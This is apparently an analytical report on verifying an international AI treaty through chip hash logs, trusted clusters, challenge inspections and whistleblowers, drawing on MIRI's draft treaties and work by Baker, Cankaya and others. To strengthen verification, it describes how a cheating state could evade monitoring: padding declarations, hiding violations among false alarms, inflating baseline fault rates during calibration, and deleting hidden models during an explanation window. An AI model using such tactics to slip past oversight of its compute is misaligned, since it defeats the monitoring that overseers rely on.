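| A proof that one piece belongs to a model | The model's size to within a factor of two, because the proof has one hash per level of the tree |
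| The chip register and the chips' logs | Which data centres run models, and when |
| The same hash logged by several chips | How many copies are running, and how many chips each one needs |
| Power readings | When the chips are busy, and perhaps what kind of work they do |
| A verdict | One bit for a pass or a fail, or up to 1.6 bits if a fault is a third possible result |

Repeated hashes are the easiest of these leaks to stop. If the same 64 different hashes repeatedly appear together, the operator has probably spread a model over 64 chips. With 80 GB of memory per chip, that model takes up at most about 5 TB. To prevent this leak, the chips could add a fresh random value to every log entry, so that no two hashes are the same. The Verifier would then have to send each entry to the trusted cluster for matching.

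Power readings are harder to hide. Baker and colleagues note that these readings may show whether chips are training a model or running one. A state that obeys the treaty has little reason to disguise its pattern of power use, so its readings may reveal more than those of a state that cheats.

Baker and colleagues consider a list of data centres less sensitive than a record of what the chips do, because the record could reveal weights and algorithms that are directly useful to a competitor. A rival could use the list to choose military targets, but the United States and the Soviet Union accepted that risk when they told each other where their nuclear bases were. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, MIRI's draft treaty, would require a register of the location, type, number and connections of chips in every cluster larger than 16 H100s.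 States would update it at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips, so a rival would know in advance where a state was expanding.

### How small leaks add up

Suppose, to use invented figures, that the register shows 10,000 H100s at one site.

1. For 100 days, the power readings look like training. At 40% of top speed, the chips could do about 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP in that time.
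2. A week later the Prover publishes a new root, so the run has probably produced a new model.
3. In a later check, the proof for one 4 MB piece of the model contains 19 hashes. The model therefore takes up between 1 and 2.1 TB, or roughly 0.5 to 1 trillion weights at 2 bytes each.
4. The site starts serving users. The number of hashes from the network taps suggests traffic of about 10 million tokens a second. At 20% of top speed, the chips do 2 × 10^18 FLOP a second, or 2 × 10^11 per token. Inference takes about 2 FLOP per token for each weight in use, so the model uses about 100 billion weights for each token.
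5. The standard estimate for training, 6 × weights × tokens, then gives about 58 trillion tokens of training data.

The Verifier now knows roughly when the state finished its model, how large the model is and how much data went into it. It also knows that the model uses only a tenth to a fifth of its weights for each token, a design choice the developer may have wanted to keep secret. These estimates are rough. If the chips ran at 10% of top speed in the fourth step instead of 20%, the estimated number of weights used per token would halve. An intelligence agency would probably value this information, though it would not let a rival copy the model.

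Verdicts can add up in a similar way. If the Verifier can choose the pass mark, it can test whether model C scores above 50%, then above 25% or 75% depending on the result, and so on. Seven results give the score to within one percentage point. Doing this for 20 subjects takes 140 bits, less than 18 bytes, and shows where the rival's best model is weak. The treaty should therefore fix the pass marks as well as limiting the number of bits. But the Verifier then can't see how close a model is to the limit, or whether each new model is getting closer.

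### Hiding the pattern

The Prover could hide how many models it has by padding its list with dummy entries, which are commitments to an agreed blank file. The North Korean escrow hid the number of sites in much the same way, with an entry for every empty point on the map. The Prover would have to add the same number of entries at every reporting date, say 50 a quarter, because it can't later turn a dummy into a new model. If it added three real models and 47 dummies, the Verifier would see only 50 new commitments.

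Padding the list with dummy entries makes it harder for the Verifier to choose models to test. If only five of 1,000 entries are real, a random draw of 100 will miss all five 59% of the time. The trusted cluster could instead open every new entry, confirm that each dummy is the blank file, and test the rest. If nobody checked the dummies, a Prover could label a forbidden model as one. The chips' hashes would match the list, and nobody would test the model. But the time the cluster takes would reveal the number of real models, unless the cluster always ran for as long as 50 tests take. The parties would have to pay for a cluster that could test 50 models a quarter, even if there were only three.

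If the Prover publishes a new root only on fixed quarterly dates, the Verifier can't tell when in the quarter a model was ready. But a model finished on 2 January wouldn't appear on the list until 1 April. If the state has to wait until then to use the model, it loses three months. If the state can use it immediately, the Verifier will have up to three months of log entries that match nothing on the list, and won't be able to tell whether they came from a new model or a forbidden one.

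The Prover could deposit each commitment, on the day it was made, with an international body that kept it sealed until the end of the quarter. This would prove that the commitment was made on time, although the Verifier would still learn of a violation late. The arrangement would also require a body that can keep secrets from the parties, but under MIRI's draft, the inspectorate (the Coalition Technical Body) may not withhold any information from the United States or China.

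Suppose the treaty lets 1,000 bits a year leave the trusted cluster. The cluster could combine each day's 10,000 checks into a one-bit verdict, which would use 365 bits a year. If a day's batch failed, the Verifier would know only that at least one of the 10,000 records was wrong, and finding one bad record would take another 14 bits. The remaining 635 bits would cover about 45 such searches. A Prover planning a violation for December could use up the allowance by causing harmless failures earlier in the year. Baker and colleagues describe a compromise in which auditors receive a fixed amount of information beyond the verdict, such as which declarations need a closer look.

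Faults need their own limit because they can leak information. A hostile tester could find out whether a model has more than 100 layers by writing a program that crashes only if it does, and the Prover might miss this when it reads the code. The parties could agree on a maximum number of faults, but a Prover could hide violations within it. If the treaty tolerated faults in 1% of checks, and the Prover could make any bad record look like a fault, then the share of bad records could be about 1% even after 10,000 checks without a failure, instead of below 0.03%.

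### Military and intelligence models

A company might tolerate the leaks that remain, but armed forces and intelligence agencies may want to hide even a model's existence. A sudden rise in activity at a military data centre could also warn a rival of an operation.

Baker and colleagues list limits on frontier models specialised for military purposes among possible treaty rules. These limits could apply to training data, such as data about weapons. Inspectors' equipment would then have to examine some of a government's most secret files. Baker and colleagues also note that small models may be enough for many narrow military tasks, and their framework isn't designed to detect small-scale use.

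The simplest arrangement would be to exempt military and intelligence sites completely. An undeclared military model would then be legal, and a government could protect any project from inspection by moving it to the defence ministry. At 40% of top speed, 10,000 exempt H100s could do 10^24 FLOP, the most that MIRI's draft allows for a training run, in about three days, and 10^26 FLOP in under ten months. The exemption would defeat a treaty meant to stop anyone from building superintelligence. It would do much less damage to a treaty meant to keep terrorists from getting help with pathogens from public chatbots, as long as the military kept its models secure.

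A state could instead confine its military models to a few separate facilities with no outside connection. Inspectors would count the chips going in and watch the exits, but would not go inside. MIRI's draft cites the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 as a precedent. For 13 years, inspectors at certain former missile factories could weigh vehicles as they left, and X-ray some of them, but could not enter the factories.

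The number of chips at such a site would limit how much new training could happen there and how many copies of an undeclared model could run. With 1,000 H100s, a training run of 10^26 FLOP would take years, although one of 10^24 FLOP would take only a month. The number of chips wouldn't limit how capable the model was, because someone could carry in a finished one on a disk. Armed forces might also reject the arrangement because a model without a connection can't analyse live intelligence or help units in the field.

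Under a third arrangement, **declaration without testing**, military models would be on the list and chips would log their use, but nobody could test the models. The Verifier could still enforce a limit on training compute. A state would have little reason to leave a military model off the list unless the model broke that limit, because declaring it wouldn't expose it to a test. Without tests, though, the Verifier would learn almost nothing about what military models can do. Developers might also move civilian models to the military list to avoid tests, although a cap on military computing would limit this.

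The Chemical Weapons Convention offers another option, called **managed access**. Any member can request a challenge inspection of a suspicious site in another member's territory. The inspected state has to let the inspectors in, but it may first remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and restrict chemical analysis to whether banned substances are present. That restriction resembles a trusted cluster reporting only pass or fail. The state may also log off its computers, which leaves the evidence at a chemical plant intact but would hide the evidence in a data centre, where inspectors need to examine the computers themselves.

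A version for AI would need records that existed before the challenge. The chips at a military site could store their hashes in a sealed log that stays unread until a challenge. Inspectors would then choose entries at random, and a trusted cluster on the site would compare them with the military models on the list and release one yes-or-no verdict. MIRI's draft allows up to 20 challenge inspections a year in each country, so a state would release at most 20 bits a year this way.

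Managed access seems likely to preserve more of the treaty's value than the other three arrangements, because the Verifier could act on a suspicion about a military model. But an undeclared model could run at the site until the rival had grounds for a challenge. MIRI acknowledges that intelligence agencies may be unable to see what happens inside a rival's military facilities, which is one reason it wants strong protection for whistleblowers. However, a whistleblower from a military project could reveal far more than whether the state had broken the treaty. Baker and colleagues would limit whistleblower programmes and staff interviews to narrow, agreed questions, though this could stop an interviewer from following up an unexpected answer.

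States must also be able to use the right to a challenge in practice. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the members of the governing council vote against it. MIRI's draft requires every member of its Executive Council to approve an inspection, and the first members would be the United States and China, so either country could block an inspection of its own bases.

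The draft doesn't exempt military sites from routine checks, but it suggests that sensitive facilities could have more automated monitoring and fewer visits by foreign inspectors. According to the draft, this would make the treaty easier to accept, but could also harm the treaty if countries saw it as unfair.

### How much disclosure is acceptable

MIRI's authors list the possibility that sensitive information might leak among the drawbacks of their agreement. They accept this drawback because they think a race to superintelligence would be worse, and they argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction is unacceptable. A government that thinks the risk of extinction is far lower would probably not accept the same drawback.

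Under the draft treaty, a developer would have to give inspectors supervised access to all of its training code and data before any training run above 10^22 FLOP. The Technical Body could also request copies of the model. Under one article, states would not gain access to models they didn't train unless the owner agreed. Another article requires the Technical Body to give the United States and China all the information it receives, which could be read to include copies of models. The drafters would need to resolve this conflict before either government could know what it was agreeing to disclose.

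Baker and colleagues make confidentiality a condition of the design. They argue that past agreements depended politically on verification methods that didn't create serious security risks by leaking information and, to a lesser extent, on protecting trade secrets. This condition would make a treaty easier for a wary government to sign, but the parties would have to wait or accept weaker checks until trusted clusters and similar equipment were available.

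The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative is fairly optimistic about verifying rules for AI in data centres, even under pessimistic technical and political assumptions. But it expects severe political difficulties with detailed rules for mobile devices that use AI in sensitive areas, such as weapons. To check a model carried on a drone, for example, inspectors would need access to the drone, which could reveal how the weapon works. A treaty could more easily cover the data centre where the state trained the model, but only if the training was large enough for inspectors to notice.

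## Who inspects, and what follows a mismatch

Someone must draw the samples, keep the logs and decide what a failed check means. Arms-control treaties have assigned this work in three ways. In party-on-party inspection, the states check each other, as the United States and Russia did under New START. Some treaties create a new organisation, such as the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). Others delegate the work to an existing one, as the Non-Proliferation Treaty did with the IAEA.

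### What past treaties chose

Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (2026), compared 99 verification mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. Bilateral treaties relied on the parties to inspect each other 95% of the time and on an organisation's inspectors 4.9% of the time. Multilateral treaties used an organisation's inspectors 47.4% of the time. Andersson Sundén and colleagues reason that two states can manage mutual inspections but hundreds can't easily coordinate them, and that a neutral secretariat's findings are harder to dismiss as political.

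The study came out of a two-day online research event run by Uppsala University, and its sample is small. If the percentages cover all 99 mechanisms, they correspond to 58 of 61 bilateral mechanisms and 18 of 38 multilateral ones. The bilateral pattern is therefore clear, but more than half of the multilateral mechanisms didn't use an organisation's inspectors. A treaty with ten mechanisms also counts ten times as much as a treaty with one. The figures also show only what negotiators chose, which may not have worked.

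An AI treaty would not fit neatly into this pattern. Its first parties would probably be the United States and China, which suggests that they would inspect each other. But the logs and network taps described in earlier sections are a form of remote monitoring, which organisations have used at eight to nine times the rate of parties that inspect each other. Andersson Sundén and colleagues expect a hybrid. They propose a new organisation that monitors continuously and sends inspectors when it detects an anomaly, and they advise against giving the IAEA the extra work.

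Staffing the inspectorate could be difficult. By one estimate, IAEA and OPCW inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Higher pay alone could solve this. Shavit estimates that 232 inspectors would be needed worldwide, and even at $1 million each they would cost $232 million a year, which is small compared with the price of the chips. A harder problem is that many inspectors would have worked for the companies they inspect, or would hope to later.

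### The agency in MIRI's draft

MIRI's treaty work includes two versions of a new body. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would create an International Superintelligence Agency, whose technical secretariat would carry out inspections. All members would vote on the agency's budget and general policy. A council of 15 would supervise the agency, with five seats for the permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten for elected states.

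Eight council votes would approve a challenge inspection, so neither the United States nor China could block one alone. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the other version, has a two-member council that gives each of them a veto. It says that this reflects who holds power over AI, and that fewer decision-makers can change the rules faster. The two-member council is probably easier for the great powers to accept, but it is weakest when one of them is the suspect. Andersson Sundén and colleagues note that states have historically failed to request challenge inspections when the violator had a powerful patron.

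The 15-member version gives the inspected state a less obvious veto, because that state has to approve the members of the inspection team. The agency would therefore need a list of accepted inspectors before any dispute began.

Besides inspecting, the agency could pause a training run that showed worrying abilities, limit the connections between chips, and require chips to stay off if it couldn't tell what they were doing. If the council found a violation, it could demand that a state give up hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend "Protective Actions", which range from sabotage to military strikes. A state with "credible evidence" could also take such action itself, and the council would review it. A misread technical finding could therefore lead to an attack on a data centre.

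### One unmatched hash

If a chip's log contains a hash that matches no piece of any declared model, the mismatch could have at least four causes. The table lists the traces each would probably leave.

| Cause | Other records from the same chips | Evidence that could settle it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hardware fault | Nearly all match | A copy of the memory that differs from a declared model by a few bits |
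| Unreported fine-tune | Many fail, on every chip that ran the altered model | The altered file and a record of how the developer made it |
| Software error | Failures begin with one update or setting | A match once the inspectors correct the setting |
| Hidden model | Failures occur wherever the model ran | A copy of the memory that no declared model explains |

Since a hash can't show how close a file is to the declared one, two of the four tests need a copy of what the chip held. The simplest form of the scheme doesn't keep these copies, but the Prover could store them for a week. If a million chips each log 80 GB every ten days, a week of copies would take up 56,000 TB. At Baker and colleagues' storage price of $90 for 2 TB, the disks would cost about $2.5 million. The Prover could still claim that a disk had failed, so a missing copy would need a penalty too.

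A party probably could not credibly blame frequent mismatches on random memory errors. Baker and colleagues cite studies that found rates of up to one and up to 30 such errors per billion hours of a device's operation. Even at the higher rate, a million chips would together have less than one error a day, and few of those errors would fall in a sampled record. However, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that one large training run has 100 to 1,000 unreported errors, which implies a much higher rate, so the parties would have to measure the rate on their own chips.

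When inspectors check an answer by re-running the request, Cankaya's exact replay prevents the Prover from blaming a mismatch on rounding. If the replay fails to reproduce the recorded answer at the declared batch size but reproduces it exactly at another, the Prover's record was wrong, either through carelessness or because the batch included undeclared requests.

### From a question to a shutdown

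Cankaya distinguishes three ways a check can fail. If the Prover can't supply data that match a logged hash, it fails the check outright. If the data match but re-running the work gives a different result, the cause may be a false record, a technical problem or a different workload, and an investigation follows. If the clusters in the sealed room produce different results from each other, they release no verdict, and an investigation also follows.

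He wants the parties to agree in advance on increasing levels of disclosure and investigation, ending with a decision on whether the mismatch came from error or malice, but he doesn't specify the levels. Baker and colleagues describe most of the steps, and the website draft adds deadlines and a referee. Together they give roughly this sequence.

1. **Repeat the check.** If the fault was in the inspectors' equipment, the second result will probably match.
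2. **Ask for an explanation.** Baker and colleagues cite arms-control research that recommends a permanent commission of experts for this. Under the website draft, the accused state has 36 hours to acknowledge a concern and five days to explain.
3. **Sample more heavily.** Inspectors take more records from the suspicious chips, interview more staff or run new tests. The IAEA does something similar when it re-counts all the nuclear material at a plant. The cost gives the Prover a reason to keep careful records.
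4. **Disclose more.** The tests could release more than a pass or a fail. More people could also read the Prover's declarations, starting with its own employees and ending, in the worst case, with the Verifier reading its code.
5. **Bring in a third party.** In the website draft, the council can hold closed technical sessions, ask the secretariat for more documents and approve a challenge inspection.
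6. **Switch off the cluster.** This stops any violation on the suspected chips while the investigation continues. At $2 per chip-hour, a figure Baker and colleagues use in another calculation, idling 10,000 chips costs $480,000 a day.

Asking the Prover to explain a mismatch before taking extra samples would warn a Prover that is cheating. It couldn't change the logged hashes, but it could delete the hidden model during the five days it has to explain. The website draft lets officials search people and vehicles leaving a site before a challenge inspection, but this wouldn't prevent deletion. It may therefore be better to take the extra samples first and mix them with the routine ones so that the Prover doesn't notice.

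A shutdown covers only declared clusters, so it offers no assurance about hidden chips. A rival could also abuse the power to demand shutdowns, for example by stopping a competitor's data centre just before a product launch. Compensation for unjustified shutdowns would discourage this, though the two sides would then argue about which ones were justified.

### Hiding among the false alarms

A state could hide cheating among the false alarms that inspectors are used to seeing. Suppose inspectors check a million of the billion requests a data centre handles each day, and one honest record in 100,000 fails the check. They will get about ten false alarms a day. If the state also makes 1,000 forbidden requests a day, the checks will catch about one of them, raising the daily total from about ten alarms to eleven.

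Nobody would notice this from a single day's total, because random variation alone moves it by about three either way. Automatic inspections, which Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose so that no state has to make an accusation, would not solve the problem either. Inspecting after every alarm would mean 3,650 inspections a year, while both MIRI drafts allow 20 challenge inspections per country. If the trigger were 25 alarms in a day, an honest state would set it off about once in 58 years, but this cheat would set it off only about once in 14 years.

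Adding up the alarms over a year works better. The state would cause 365 extra alarms on top of 3,650, and random variation would account for only about 60. But the inspectors would need to know the normal rate to within much less than 10%. Cankaya proposes testing the system before use to learn which false alarms are typical and what causes them. A state planning to cheat could cause extra faults during those tests to make the normal rate look higher. Inspectors could guard against this by measuring the rate with harmless records of their own, or by comparing similar data centres in both countries.

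The main reply to the objection is that inspectors don't have to judge alarms only by their number. Cankaya points out that to keep its cheating secret, a state has to escape detection every time. If investigators recognise a real violation only 20% of the time, and there is one real violation among the alarms each day, the chance of recognising at least one within 30 days is 99.9%.

This reply assumes that investigations rarely mistake innocent faults for violations. If they do so for 1% of innocent faults, an honest state will face about 36 false accusations a year. One reader, commenting on Naci Cankaya's draft, argues that the rate of false alarms limits what any escalation procedure can attribute, whoever runs it, and doubts that anyone can build a fix for attribution. Cankaya warns that an agreement will quickly collapse if the Verifier treats every technical bug as a deliberate violation.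 He cites the mistaken intelligence about Iraq's weapons as an example of the danger of acting on ambiguous signs.

Wider sampling can distinguish some of these cases. Suppose inspectors check another 10,000 records from the chips that triggered an alarm. They should expect about 0.1 further alarms if the first mismatch was an isolated fault, and about 100 if an undeclared model did 1% of the work on those chips. But if the state has scattered its 1,000 forbidden requests evenly across the data centre, the extra sample will probably contain none of them.

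The best way to catch scattered violations is to lower the false-alarm rate. At one in ten million, inspectors would get one false alarm every ten days, so cheating that caused one alarm a day would stand out within weeks. Exact replay might make this possible, but nobody has measured its false-alarm rate on a large model in ordinary use.

Baker and colleagues suggest a further deterrent against many small, ambiguous violations. The other parties could impose part of a penalty, or the full penalty with some probability. This lets them respond without being certain that a violation occurred, but they would sometimes penalize an honest state with unreliable equipment.

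### What people can add

The four causes of a mismatch differ in who would know about them. Probably nobody planned a hardware fault. Engineers may have discussed a software error in bug reports, and a team that fine-tuned a model knows that it did so. Baker and colleagues list the people likely to know about an undeclared use of a known cluster, including the engineers, the cluster's managers, the officials who ordered the undeclared use, and the specialists who got around the monitoring. One academic they interviewed estimated that the United States has only 100 to 200 hardware security researchers, so a Verifier might be able to offer most of them a chance to speak.

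They also describe a way for employees to check a declaration without revealing secrets. The Prover loads its declaration onto a computer in a supervised room, and an employee who worked on the project reads it where neither the Prover nor the Verifier can see the screen. The Verifier receives only a hash, which shows that the employee saw the same declaration the inspectors have. The employee can then say privately whether the declaration is true. If all visits last equally long, the Prover can't tell who reported a problem.

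A human report can change how inspectors interpret an ambiguous finding. Suppose the technical evidence leaves a 10% chance that a mismatch was a violation, and an engineer then gives an account that is nine times as likely if there was a violation as if there wasn't. The chance rises to 50%, which would justify more sampling but not a penalty. Several employees repeating the same rumour would add much less evidence than several with independent knowledge.

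People can also lie. A reward for whistleblowers may attract false allegations, so Baker and colleagues suggest paying only when someone can confirm the claim independently. A rival could also plant an informant. A state could deter real whistleblowers by limiting a secret project to a few loyal people and threatening their families. The website draft would offer whistleblowers and their families asylum and treat retaliation as a violation, but this would help only those who can leave the country.

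Intelligence agencies don't depend on volunteers, and a state can use them without the Prover's cooperation. But other countries can't easily check the agencies' evidence, and publishing it may expose the source. The *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* draft would ban all its members from interfering with satellites and similar methods. That would depart from precedent, because all ten such bans in the Uppsala data are in bilateral treaties.

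A tip is most useful when it tells inspectors where to look. If an informant says that a cluster ran an undeclared model during the second week of March, the inspectors can draw 1,000 of that cluster's records from that week. If the model produced 1% of those records, and each check catches a bad record, the chance of finding at least one is more than 99.99%. The inspectors could then confront the state with the failed records without mentioning the informant. This works only if the cluster kept logs, so a tip about hidden chips would need a challenge inspection instead.
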